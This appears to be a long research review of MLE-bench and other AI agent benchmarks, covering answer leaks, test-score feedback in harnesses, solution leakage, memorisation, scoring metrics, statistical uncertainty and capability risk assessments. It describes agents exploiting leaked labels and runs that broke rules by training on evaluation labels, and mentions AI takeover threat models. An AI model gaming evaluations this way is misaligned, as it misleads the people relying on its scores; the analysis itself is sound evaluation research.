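The clearest case is random-acts-of-pizza. Its data come from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers for a free pizza, and the task is to predict which requests succeed. One field gives the username of the person who sent the pizza, if known. Since an unsuccessful request has no giver, an agent can get the answer from that field without training a model.

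In the other three cases, files supplied with the test examples contain the answers or something close to them. This may be because MLE-bench makes its test sets from training examples. A training example can come with extra files that describe its answer, and whoever moves the example to the test set has to remember to remove those files.

Each competition is worth 1.3 percentage points of the full medal rate, so these four leaks could add at most 5.3 points. Only the pizza competition is in MLE-bench Lite, where each medal counts for more. The list is probably far from complete, since an audit in May 2026 found that the hidden answers could be recovered for 74 of the 75 competitions.

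OpenAI has postponed the repairs because new scores would no longer be comparable with those already on the leaderboard. It plans to release the repairs together in a second version of the benchmark, then archive and replace the current leaderboard. Until then, it asks developers to include the faulty competitions in their overall scores. This keeps the entries consistent, but a team that removes the leaks from its own copy can only lower its score.

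Brilliantov and colleagues fixed the tasks in their selection that leaked answers or were broken, and published the exact changes to the preparation scripts. This makes their comparison of harnesses more trustworthy, but it also means their medal rates are based on slightly different tasks from the leaderboard's.

### Skill or failed measurement?

Kaggle competitors have long looked for leaks, and there is a reasonable case for counting this as skill. An agent that notices the leak in the giver's username field has looked closely at the data, as a good engineer should. If the original entrants had the same field and used it, an agent that ignores it competes at a disadvantage.

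But a model that relies on the giver's name is useless for its stated purpose, because nobody knows the giver until the pizza has been sent. People read a medal as evidence that an agent can build a good predictive model, and a one-line rule doesn't show that. If the leak arose when MLE-bench's makers created a new test set, the human teams never had it, so comparing the agent with them isn't fair either.

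In its known-issues list, OpenAI recommends removing the leaking files from the kidney task but dropping the pizza competition. It doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that some human entrants in the pizza competition may have used the leaking field, and removing it now wouldn't correct the leaderboard.

A benchmark that reports a single medal rate would do better to treat an exploited leak as a failed measurement. Finding a leak is useful, but an engineer who found one at work would be expected to warn whoever ordered the model. A fair test of leak-finding would have to grade that warning, which MLE-bench can't do because the agent submits only a table of predictions. An agent that notices a leak but trains its model without using it will usually score lower than one that exploits it.

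### The leakage mark and the paused leaderboard

The leaderboard has a "Known Leakage" column. For submissions since 24 April 2025, OpenAI ticks it when the developers say their agent uses leaked test labels, so a blank means only that they reported no such use. The two ticked entries are Disarray, with a medal rate of 77.8%, and LoongFlow, with 62.7%.

*Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)* (hundredwz, 2026) submitted results for LoongFlow, which keeps a pool of solutions and decides which to develop further. In the discussion below the entry, a commenter called AtrixTang pointed out that the harness graded every attempt against the hidden test answers and used the score to guide its search. The answers could therefore influence the search without a faulty task file. AtrixTang considered this use of the scores equivalent to training on the test set and wanted a separate leaderboard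 for such entries.

Another commenter, JunnHuo, pointed out that many teams publish only their scores, so outsiders can't check whether they did the same thing. A maintainer replied that teams don't have to provide source code or a full description of their method, and accepted the entry on 20 February 2026.

Test scores do not measure an agent's skill if the harness shows them to the agent, regardless of any leaks in the data. Kaggle's public leaderboard never shows teams their scores on the data that decide the final ranking, and seeing those scores could help an agent considerably. In experiments by Toledo and colleagues, just choosing the final submission by test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points.

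LoongFlow's score doesn't show how much it gained. It is only 1.3 points above the best unmarked entries, but those entries used a stronger model from the same family. Disarray leads the same entries by 16 points, or about 12 competitions. That is three times as many competitions as the maintainers list as having answer leaks, so those leaks alone can't explain the lead. Disarray also combined four models, and its code isn't public.

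The mark relies on teams to disclose that they used test labels. This penalises honesty, because a team that discloses it gets a tick, while one that doesn't looks as if it never used them. The maintainers later moved the marked entries to a separate table, and in March 2026 a user complained on the project's page that they had done this inconsistently. Jin and colleagues cite this complaint and report that the leaderboard has since paused new submissions to keep results fair and comparable.

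The maintainers' notice of the pause dates from 24 April 2026, according to *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026), which was submitted three weeks later to put the result on record. The submission includes a disclosure that the harness doesn't show the agent any signal derived from the test set. This is more explicit than a blank column, but it is still the developer's own claim.

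The submission also shows why someone should check entries. warlockee reports medals in 20 of 22 competitions for the harness Orze, but the list includes Spaceship Titanic, which isn't in MLE-bench Lite, in place of the official New York taxi competition. Orze got no medal for the taxi task, which warlockee blames on a fault in the grader. On the official list, the result would be 19 of 22, or 86.4%, from a single run. However, Orze won only silver in the pizza competition, where a perfect score would have earned gold, so it evidently didn't fully exploit that leak.

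### Solutions that a harness supplies

A harness can give its agent a competition's solution without using the test labels. Many recent harnesses supply advice drawn from other machine-learning tasks, and Jin and colleagues describe several ways this advice can include a solution to the competition being tested.

Web search during the run is one way solutions can leak. The harnesses MLE-STAR and MARS look up strong models and winning solutions to similar tasks, and their developers don't report limiting the search to other competitions. Kaggle winners often publish their solutions, so a search for similar tasks can easily return a winning solution to the task being tested.

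Another is a knowledge base that the developers compile beforehand. MLEvolve and its predecessor AutoMLGen have one, and their developers don't report whether they left out the benchmark's competitions. The leaderboard's leakage mark covers test labels, so the lack of a mark on MLEvolve's entry doesn't settle this. Chan and colleagues ask developers to report any partial or complete Kaggle solutions in an agent's prompts, but the leaderboard has no column for this.

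Some developers, including those of R&D-Agent and ML-Master 2.0, excluded the target competitions by name. That isn't quite enough, because Kaggle often reruns competitions in new editions. Jin and colleagues give the example of two AI Mathematical Olympiad contests, Progress Prize 1 and Progress Prize 2. The second contest's description refers to the first, and one of the second contest's gold-medal notebooks reuses code from the first contest's winning solution. A developer who tests an agent on Progress Prize 1 and blocks only that name would leave the winning code in the knowledge base.

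Memory can cause the same problem. Some harnesses record lessons after each competition and give them to the agent in the next. People learn this way too, and it isn't leakage in itself. But if the agent attempts the later of two contests first, its notes may include material from the earlier contest's winners, which it can then use in the earlier contest. The order of the tasks therefore matters, but MLE-bench doesn't specify one.

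### How MLE-InsightBench controls the sources

Jin and colleagues built MLE-InsightBench to find out how much agents benefit from advice from other competitions when solutions to the target competition are excluded. It has 160 Kaggle competitions from 2020 or later, grouped into 12 domains such as medical images and quantitative finance. One competition in each domain is a target, and the other 148 are sources of advice.

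A source must be a "causal non-descendant" of the target, a competition that the target can't have influenced. If the target is the 2025 edition of a contest, the 2024 edition is allowed, because a real entrant in 2025 could have studied it. Later editions are excluded, as are competitions whose winners reused the target's solutions. An unrelated competition is allowed even if it took place after the target.

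Using only competitions that ended before the target as sources would be simpler. It would also be safer, because ideas spread among Kaggle entrants without any copied code, and people who judge influence case by case can miss it. Jin and colleagues decided against strict date order because the latest competition in a domain was sometimes too slow or too hard to set up as a target. With an older target, date order would have excluded useful sources that ended later.

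As a further precaution, the language model that wrote the advice from the winners' notebooks and accounts had to support each piece with passages from those sources. It could follow links, except to addresses matching any of 1,985 blocked patterns taken from the targets' materials. The agents being tested had no web search.

The advice raised the average normalized score from 0.302 to 0.676 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and six 12-hour runs per task. The mean score improved on all 12 targets, and the gain was statistically significant on 11. On this scale, 0 is the worst run on a task among the main setups compared and 1 is the best, so the increase doesn't mean that the models became twice as accurate.

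One target task is to forecast the electricity that Estonian customers with solar panels produce and consume each hour. During the test, the latest measurements arrive two days late. An agent without advice wrote a solution that used averages ending two hours before each forecast. Those averages were available in validation, where the solution had an error of 29, but not in the test, where the error rose to 234. Advice from contests on COVID-19 cases, small businesses and retail sales included a warning to use only data old enough to be available. A solution that followed this warning had a validation error of 32 and a test error of 57.

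The improvement wasn't leakage, since none of the source competitions was about energy. A knowledge base can therefore raise scores without leaking answers, so using one isn't enough reason to suspect a harness.

The largest relative gain was on Image Matching 2025, where the average score rose from 21.1 to 35.2. The sources for that task include Image Matching 2024, which some agents chose to read about in detail. The rules allowed this, but it suggests how valuable a closely related edition can be. If a later edition gets through a filter that checks only names, the gain may be just as large. For most leaderboard entries, readers can't tell how much of the gain came from general lessons and how much from the target's own solution.

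### What models remember from training

Most of Kaggle is public, so a model may have seen MLE-bench's competitions, their winning solutions and even the examples now used for testing. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4's base model the first few rows of data from Kaggle's Titanic competition, and it reproduced several more. They also tried to test Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Google's service kept blocking its output as too close to existing material, which it calls recitation. Ordinary code can also resemble existing code, so the blocks are only weak evidence of memorisation.

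Because the plagiarism check can't detect remembered ideas, Chan and colleagues ran two further tests with GPT-4o.

The MLE-bench researchers first measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition. They gave it the text of the competition's main page and the five most popular discussion posts, where winners often explain their approach. They defined familiarity as the average probability the model assigned to each token in this text, given the tokens before it. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. The researchers found no correlation between familiarity and GPT-4o's performance.

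The lack of a correlation is reassuring, but other differences between competitions could hide an effect. For example, a famous competition may be both more familiar and harder, so the two influences would partly cancel out. Some text is also easy to predict even if the model has never seen it.

In a second, more direct test, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the competition's name, every mention of Kaggle and any text that wasn't strictly necessary. If GPT-4o had relied on recognising a competition and recalling its solution, its medal rate should have fallen. Using AIDE, it won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones.

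The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the results are still compatible with a drop of about 2.4 points, or more than a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. Rewriting the description also doesn't change the data, so a model trained on material about the pizza competition might well identify it from the column names.

Neither test can rule out memorization in newer models, and Chan and colleagues say they make no guarantees about them. Later models have had more chances to train on Kaggle material, including discussion of MLE-bench itself. They are also better at using what they remember. GPT-4o often failed to produce a valid submission. Knowing that the winners combined five large networks is little help to an agent that can't get one of them to run, but it could help an agent that can build all five win a medal.

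The checks from 2026 don't settle the question. Brilliantov and colleagues checked their MLE-bench tasks directly for contamination but still consider it plausible that the benchmark is contaminated. Contamination is less of a concern for their NatureBench results, because an agent can't succeed there just by remembering a paper's method.

Jin and colleagues preferred recent competitions as targets, which reduces the risk of contamination, but they couldn't control what their models had seen in training. They argue that contamination would affect runs with and without advice equally, so it might inflate the scores but not the difference between them. This is probably mostly right, but it would be wrong if the advice reminded a model of a solution it wouldn't otherwise have recalled.

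If two harnesses use the same model, both benefit from any solutions it has memorized, so memorization should have little effect on the difference between their scores. It is much more likely to distort comparisons with human teams, because the model may have been trained on winners' accounts of their solutions, which the original entrants couldn't have read before the competition ended.

### Entering live competitions

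Developers can avoid much of this by entering an agent in a competition that is still open. No winning solution exists yet, Kaggle keeps the test labels private, and all entrants are scored on the same data and have access to the same generation of tools. *CoMind* (2025) entered its harness in eight open competitions, where it beat 92.6% of the human entrants on average.

The data in a live competition can still contain leaks, but the human entrants can find them too. Entrants can also read the notebooks and discussions that others publish during the competition. CoMind was designed to use such material, so its rank partly reflects other people's work, as many human ranks do.

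Live results are hard to reproduce, however, because nobody can run another harness under the same conditions once a competition has closed and its solutions are public. Eight competitions is also a small sample, and the developers choose which ones to enter. A live result is therefore a good check on whether an agent's ability carries over to new problems, but a poor way to compare two harnesses a few points apart. The human baseline is also changing, because entrants can now use their own coding agents.

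## Medals, percentiles and saturation: rescoring the same runs

Even when no answers leak, the ranking of two agents can depend on how researchers turn their test scores into a single result. In the cactus competition, for example, only a perfect score wins a medal, so a medal rate counts an AUC of 0.99996 the same as a random guess, even though it reaches the 87.7th percentile.

Ko and colleagues found that such effects can reverse a ranking. Their *MLE-World* paper, from October 2026, is about a small model that predicts what a program will print, including errors and validation scores, without running it. They used the predictions to guide AIDE's search in five ways and compared the results with ordinary AIDE. In a version called Fusion, the agent drafts four programs, gets a prediction for each and combines them into a new one. In Pairwise, a language model compares the drafts two at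 a time and keeps the winner. Each version had 51 runs of eight hours, three on each of 17 tasks from MLE-bench Lite:

| Version | Valid submissions | Gold | Any medal | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AIDE | 40 | 6 (11.8%) | 11 (21.6%) | 36.9 |
| Fusion | 49 | 3 (5.9%) | 11 (21.6%) | 47.2 |
| Pairwise | 47 | 8 (15.7%) | 14 (27.5%) | 42.8 |

Ordinary AIDE won gold twice as often as Fusion and tied with it on medals of any kind, but its average percentile was ten points lower. Fusion produced more valid submissions, and those that didn't win gold averaged about the 46th percentile, compared with the 38th for AIDE.

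The gold rates depend on very few runs. Across all six versions, 17 of the 31 golds came from one competition, on detecting insults in online comments, where only 50 teams had entered and the top five got gold. Twelve of the 17 tasks produced no gold, and nine produced no medal. AIDE's lead over Fusion is three golds, which could easily be luck. Fusion's percentile lead wasn't stable either. In later 12-hour runs, it was only 2.1 points, with a standard error of 3.1. The comparison shows that the measures can disagree, but it is weak evidence about which version is better.

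### Three scores for the same submissions

Besides the any-medal rate, researchers often report the percentile, or share of human entries beaten, which Hambardzumyan and colleagues calculate as

100 × (N − R) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of entries and R is the submission's rank. *MLEvolve* (2026) uses the name "beat ratio" for the average of this figure over all tasks. A *scaled score* measures how far a submission gets from a baseline, worth 0, to a reference, worth 1:

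(score − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

Suppose three competitions have identical leaderboards with 1,000 teams each. The median accuracy is 0.80, bronze starts at 0.88 and gold at 0.90. The scaled score uses the median as its baseline and the gold threshold as its reference, and anything below the median counts as 0. Three invented agents enter all three competitions:

| Agent | Accuracies | Any-medal rate | Percentiles (average) | Scaled scores (average) |
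|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88, 0.88, 0.70 | 67% | 90, 90, 20 (67) | 0.8, 0.8, 0 (0.53) |
| B | 0.87, 0.87, 0.87 | 0% | 86, 86, 86 (86) | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 (0.70) |
| C | 0.99, 0.84, 0.80 | 33% | 100, 70, 50 (73) | 1.9, 0.4, 0 (0.77) |

Agent A has the highest medal rate, B the highest percentile and C the highest scaled score. All three rankings are correct. A most often matches a strong human team, B never does badly, and in one competition C did far better than any human team. If the scaled score were capped at 1, C's average would fall to 0.47, moving it from first place to last.

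Percentiles also depend on who else took part. Suppose 1,000 more teams had entered each competition by copying a public notebook with an accuracy of 0.875. B would fall from the 86th percentile to the 43rd, while A's average would stay at 67. A would move from last place to first, even though no agent's accuracy had changed.

A normalized score depends on the two end points of its scale, so readers can't interpret it without knowing both. In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), the scale runs from the worst human result to the best. If these were 0.50 and 0.92, B's accuracy of 0.87 would score 88 out of 100. *FML-bench* (2026) divides the gain over a baseline by the metric's whole theoretical range, so with a baseline of 0.80 the same accuracy would score 0.07 out of 1.

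### Statistical tiers

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best agents. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) rescored published runs from eight benchmarks, including MLE-bench, to test whether the scoring could be the cause. The usual explanation is that the tasks have become too easy, and the usual response is to write harder ones.

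They first sorted the agents into *tiers*, groups of agents whose scores on a benchmark are too close to separate. The best agent starts the top tier. Each following agent in the ranking joins the current tier unless it is significantly worse than that tier's leader, in which case it starts a new one.

The researchers tested whether one agent was significantly worse than another by comparing every pair task by task and dividing the average difference by its standard error. Ten agents make 45 pairs, so a few large differences would turn up by chance even if all the agents were equally good. The researchers therefore shuffled the agents' names within each task many times and recorded the largest difference among all the pairs each time. They counted a real difference as significant only if it exceeded nearly all of these chance differences, which keeps the probability of wrongly separating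 any pair at about 5%.

Two agents in the same tier aren't necessarily equally good. The benchmark may simply have too few tasks to show the difference between them.

### Two ways that pass/fail grading loses information

Most of the benchmarks reduce each run to a pass or a fail. Dong and colleagues found that this can fail in two ways.

Pass/fail results are too coarse to rank agents that score close together. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair faults in real software, the top ten agents are within 3.6 percentage points of each other and form a single tier. The tests also accept some faulty repairs. A stricter set of tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted repairs. Correcting for this reversed the order of 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs in the ranking, about as many as deleting the same share of passes at random, so the order of neighbours was mostly noise.

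The other problem is that an agent gets no credit for doing better than the pass mark. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests, each with a numerical score. Its official scoring puts the top ten models in three tiers. When Dong and colleagues rescored the same runs as pass or fail, with the median human's score as the pass mark, all ten fell into one tier because five of the models passed 39 of the 40 contests. Adding credit for scores above the pass mark restored all three tiers, but partial credit for scores below it didn't help.

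A higher pass mark creates the opposite problem of too many zeros. When the researchers required agents to match the contest winner, 89% of the models from before 2026 scored zero on every contest, although the newer models separated into two tiers.

Some pass/fail tests measure how well a solution performs and then discard the measurement. One task in the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 asks the agent to speed up a database query. The test times the query but reports only whether it was fast enough. Dong and colleagues reran 13 tasks of this kind and kept the measurements. On a task about financial portfolios, every run by Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed. Claude's programs were typically 10.9 times as fast as the starting version, while the other two models' were typically 1.3 times as fast.

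### A clipped score

Dong and colleagues propose a scaled score that continues beyond the reference but stops at 3. For quantities such as running time, it uses ratios:

log(result / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)

If the baseline takes 8 seconds and the reference takes 4, a program that takes 2 seconds scores 2, and one that takes 1 second scores 3. Each halving of the time adds one point. A program that takes half a second would score 4, but scores are capped at 3. Results worse than the baseline get 0.

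The limit prevents one task from dominating the average. In a benchmark on speeding up software, the expert reference for one task was 1.001 times as fast as the baseline. Without a limit, that task would have made up a third of the total score.

For Kaggle metrics, the researchers use the simple scaled score with the same limits, because many of these metrics have no natural zero. This score also gives the same result whether a task reports accuracy or error, unlike MLAgentBench's 10% rule.

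### On MLE-bench, medals worked better

Dong and colleagues rescored runs by 27 agents on 74 of MLE-bench's competitions. As in the invented example, they used the median submission as the baseline and the gold threshold as the reference. They also report a saturation index, which is near 0 when the first and fifth agents are clearly different and near 1 when the gap between them is within the noise. The index can be converted into the lead of the first agent over the fifth, measured in standard errors:

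| Score | Tiers among the top ten | Saturation index | Lead of first over fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any medal | 4 | 0.10 | 4.5 standard errors |
| Scaled score, stopping at gold | 3 | 0.52 | 2.4 |
| Scaled score, stopping at 3 | 3 | 0.73 | 1.6 |

Medals still separated the leading agents, and did so more clearly than the continuous score. Only 10.8% of the runs beat the gold threshold, so medals discarded little information about scores above it. The researchers attribute the continuous score's weaker separation to extreme values in the Kaggle metrics.

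Some of these extremes probably come from competitions where the median and gold scores are almost equal. If the median is 0.980 and gold is 0.981, an agent that scores 0.983 gets 3 points, the same as it would get for just reaching gold in three other competitions. OpenAI's list of known issues includes several competitions with leaderboards this crowded. Dong and colleagues recommend leaving out tasks where the reference barely beats the baseline.

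The result doesn't show that medals are the best measure of skill. A score with more tiers separates agents more reliably, but the difference may come from something other than skill, such as a leak that only some agents exploit. The researchers also didn't test leaderboard percentiles on MLE-bench. On ALE-Bench, they tested a different kind of percentile, which ranked each run among other models' runs, and found that adding or removing models reversed the order of up to a third of the pairs. MLE-bench avoids this problem because its human leaderboards are fixed, but the 80th percentile can still be much harder to reach in one competition than in another.

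### The case for percentiles

Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose percentiles as the main measure for AIRA2. On a hard task, an agent can improve from the 5th percentile to the 55th without winning a medal, so its medal rate doesn't change. The clipped score would also miss most of this progress, because it counts everything below the median as 0. With medals, a tiny difference in score near a threshold can also decide whether a run counts as a success or a failure.

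Ko and colleagues chose percentiles for similar reasons, but they also describe a weakness. Where human scores are close together, a small improvement in score produces a large jump in percentile. In a competition on converting written English into spoken form, for example, an accuracy of 0.964 is at the 6th percentile and 0.990 is at the 47th.

These arguments are compatible with Dong and colleagues' MLE-bench result because the two sides studied different agents. A pass/fail measure is most informative when agents pass about half the time. The small models that Ko and colleagues used won medals in only 22% of runs, so most differences between their agents were below the medal thresholds. The leading agents on the public leaderboard win medals in more than half of the competitions.

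As agents improve, percentiles will saturate too, because an agent that beats every human team can't rank any higher. After 24 hours, AIRA2 with Gemini 3 Pro was already at the 100th percentile in all three runs on four of its 30 competitions. On those tasks, neither medals nor percentiles could show that another agent was better. A scaled score with room above the reference could show this if its end points were far enough apart.

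### Uncertainty over seeds and over tasks

Most MLE-bench results are averages over three *seeds* (repeated runs of the same agent on the same task), reported with a standard error. The standard error can mean two different things. *Operand Quant* (Sahney, Gorthi and colleagues, 2025) reports a medal rate of 39.56% on the full benchmark, plus or minus 5.65 percentage points. A copy of the leaderboard in *ScienceFlow* lists the same medal rate plus or minus 0.44.

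Three runs that won 30, 30 and 29 medals across the 75 competitions would average 39.56%, with a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. This standard error measures how much the average might change if the developers ran the agent again on the same competitions with different seeds.

The larger figure matches √(0.3956 × 0.6044 / 75), or 5.65 points. This uncertainty over tasks indicates how much the result might change with 75 other competitions of the same kind. The calculation treats the competitions as a random sample from a larger set, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for benchmark questions. It is only approximate here, because Chan and colleagues picked the competitions by hand.

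If an agent succeeds and fails on the same tasks every time, its score has almost no uncertainty over seeds but can have a lot over tasks. In every run by Sahney and colleagues, eleven of the competitions counted as failures because of problems with the data or software, so they added nothing to the variation between seeds.

The two kinds of error can appear in the same table. Hambardzumyan and colleagues list a medal rate of 72.2% ± 4.7 for AIRA2 and 78.9% ± 1.1 for CobraAgent. AIRA2's error matches the formula for 90 independent runs, while CobraAgent's matches the variation between three averages. CobraAgent's result therefore looks about four times as precise, although both agents ran three times on the same 30 tasks.

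As with Terminal-Bench-Science, runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so even 4.7 points underestimates the uncertainty over tasks. If all three runs on a task always had the same result, the standard error would be 8.2 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives examples from other benchmarks where accounting for related questions more than tripled the standard error.

A comparison between two agents should use the difference between their scores on each task, so that the difficulty they share cancels out. The conclusion can still depend on how the standard error is estimated. In the 12-hour runs by Ko and colleagues, their best guided version led ordinary AIDE by 6.7 percentile points. That lead looks convincing with the standard error of 2.5 points they got by resampling the tasks, but not with the standard error of about 4.9 points implied by the variation between seeds.

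### What three seeds can show

Three runs give only a rough idea of how much results vary, so a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the average, compared with about two when there are many runs. ScienceFlow's three runs won medals in 54, 53 and 51 competitions, an average of 70.2% with a standard error of 1.2 points. The interval therefore runs from about 65% to 75%, even before allowing for uncertainty over tasks.

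Small task sets cause a similar problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual confidence intervals when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. If an agent won a medal in all 22 MLE-bench Lite competitions, the usual formula would give a standard error of zero, wrongly implying that the agent could never fail on a similar task.

Three seeds provide even less evidence about a single competition. An agent with a 63% chance of a medal in each run would still fail to win one in all three runs about 5% of the time.

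*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured this variation on one task, in which the agent had to improve a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The researchers paired three harnesses with two models and ran each pairing 52 times. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107 AUC, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages.

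They then worked out what would happen if someone compared two pairings with the same model using only three runs of each. The weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible comparisons. To detect a difference reliably, they estimate that each side needs about

16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

runs. For the largest differences between harnesses that they observed on two related models, this meant 39 runs each on one model and 113 on the other.

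A full MLE-bench result varies less than this because much of the luck cancels out over 75 competitions. Three seeds can therefore reveal a large difference in average medal rate on those competitions, but they can't reliably rank agents a few points apart or show which is better at a particular task.

Some developers run fewer than three seeds. *Praxist* (2026) reports medal rates for PRAXIST and Claude Code from one run per competition, and keeps them separate from the public leaderboard's averages.

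### Why the best of three runs isn't a medal rate

A developer who counts a success whenever at least one of three runs wins a medal is reporting pass@3, not the medal rate. An agent with a 30% chance of a medal on each run of every competition would score 66% this way, and would look more than twice as good as an equally capable agent whose developer reports the average.

The difference is much smaller for ScienceFlow, whose three runs mostly won medals in the same competitions. At least one run won a medal in 54 of the 75 competitions (72.0%), while the average across runs was 70.2%. The best single run also won medals in 54, so the other two won none in the competitions it had missed. ScienceFlow's developers call the 72.0% descriptive and use the average as their main result.

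Running an agent three times and keeping the best result can still be useful. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka chose the best of three attempts using a labelled evaluation set that the agents could also see. This raised the median AUC on hidden data by 0.0081. But they first had to reject ten of the 312 runs for breaking the rules, either by training on the evaluation labels or by calculating features from the whole batch of flights, which were supposed to be scored one by one. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores in the experiment.

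## From Kaggle tasks to machine-learning research

Before anyone enters a Kaggle competition, its organisers have chosen a problem that the data can answer, collected and labelled the data, and picked a metric. Chan and colleagues count this among MLE-bench's limitations, because real AI research often includes working out all three.

A high medal rate on Kaggle tasks is better evidence that an agent can carry out experiments than that it can choose them. A medal suggests that the agent can write training code, repair it and manage a long run, which researchers also need to do. It is no evidence that the agent can do the other work needed to train a language model to reason better, such as finding a test that responds to small improvements, measuring how much the test score changes when the same training is repeated, and checking whether someone has already published the idea.

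Kaggle-style contests also rarely require a new method, so *MLRC-Bench* uses research competitions from machine-learning conferences and workshops. In early 2025, the best agent tested closed only 9.3% of the gap between the supplied baseline and the top human entry.

### Why the scores appear in risk assessments

AI companies watch these abilities because they could create a feedback loop, where a model helps build a better model that then does research even faster. Chan and colleagues warned that models could then improve faster than people learn to understand and control them.

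For this reason, OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. MLE-bench can't measure that directly. A low medal rate is some evidence that a model is below the level, but only if the harness let the model perform close to its full ability. AIDE raised o1-preview's medal rate on MLE-bench Lite almost fivefold, so testing the model without AIDE would have badly underestimated it.

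A high medal rate doesn't show that a model has reached the level either, so the test becomes less useful as scores rise. Anthropic had this problem with its own automated tests of AI research. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in February 2026, describes most of them as saturated. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a staff survey, in which none of the 16 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. A survey can cover the whole job, but this one was small, and the respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

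METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, treats the automation of AI research as one of two developments that could lead to an AI takeover. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it judged that further development would pose a low risk. It based this judgement on a six-month extrapolation of the trend in its own test results under aggressive assumptions, the model's reasoning records, and OpenAI's statements about training and expected abilities. METR couldn't rule out a sudden break in the trend.

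A year later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

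This is much closer than any medal rate to the danger the companies worry about, but it is harder to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### RE-Bench: experts and agents with the same time limit

METR had earlier built *RE-Bench* (2024) to compare agents directly with human researchers. People and agents do the same seven tasks under the same conditions. Each participant gets a starting solution, a machine with one to six Nvidia H100 GPUs, and a way to score progress.

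| Area | What the participant has to do |
|---|---|
| Training speed | Make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing its result |
| GPU code | Write a fast low-level program for a calculation on a long list of numbers |
| Repair | Restore a language model whose word representations someone has scrambled |
| Scaling | Use small experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger training run |
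| Architecture | Build a language model without some standard operations, such as division |
| Fine-tuning | Train the small model GPT-2 to answer questions |
| Harness design | Get an older model to solve programming problems in the language Rust |

These tasks are closer to the work of an AI company than most Kaggle competitions are, but METR still supplies the problem and the metric.

METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1, but attempts can score higher. The experts scored above 0 in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%.

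Whether agents or experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per task, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, split across separate attempts with only the best one counted, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

The agents' early lead probably came from speed. They could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, while an expert may need much of the first two hours to understand the code. After that, the agents gained less than the experts from extra time. METR would have concluded from a two-hour test alone that agents were far better than experts at research engineering, and from a 32-hour test alone that the opposite was true.

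MLE-bench can't show this kind of reversal, because the human teams never worked under its 24-hour limit. But the agents in these comparisons are now two years old, so the point at which people overtook them is weak evidence about current models.

### METR's 2026 results on longer tasks

By November 2026, models could complete tasks well beyond those time limits. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results on METR's main measure, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

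METR has usually estimated the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If β is 1 and the horizon is 27 hours, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 27 / 4 hours, or just under seven. A horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean that someone can leave the model alone for a day and trust the result.

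The estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about these times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The check did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

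Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The models did worse when success depended on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

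Designing a useful test is an ordinary part of AI research, and a Kaggle organiser does it for the entrants. METR's result is still hard to convert into a measure of ability, because its staff may reject most human proposals too, and a design they can't use might suit another group. But there is some reason to expect slower progress in designing tests than in coding. A model can be trained to code by rewarding it when the code works, and there is no equally simple way to reward it for designing a useful test, although models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

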